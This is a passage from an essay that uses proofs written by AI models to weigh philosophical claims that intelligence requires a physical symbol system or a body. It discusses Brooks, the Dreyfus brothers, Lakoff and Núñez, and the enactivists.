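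The proofs are evidence against Newell and Simon's claim that only a physical symbol system can be intelligent, unless the text that a model writes for itself counts as part of such a system. They also refute several claims on the embodied side. If intelligence is the ability to solve hard new problems, a machine can have it without a living body or any body that moves. Brooks was wrong to claim in 1991 that a system without a body could not begin to acquire knowledge. The Dreyfus brothers expected a network to generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and had a similar body, but these models extend mathematics in ways that mathematicians accept.

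Other claims about embodiment survive in a narrower form. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez traced mathematical ideas to bodily experience, such as collecting objects or moving along a path. People may have acquired the ideas that way, but bodily experience can't be a requirement for using them. Enactivists who define thinking as what a living thing does to stay alive can say that the models do not think, but they must then accept that proving theorems does not require thinking. The proofs are not evidence about whether a machine can feel or could learn to light a match.

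The models still had some connection to bodies. OpenAI's models learn from images as well as text, so the proofs are stronger evidence about the role of movement than about the role of sight. People with bodies also wrote the mathematics the models learned from. AlphaZero mastered chess without human games because the rules determine who has won. If a system started from Lean's rules alone, with no human text or library of proofs, and arrived at interesting mathematics, it would show that the body is unnecessary even indirectly, through human writing.
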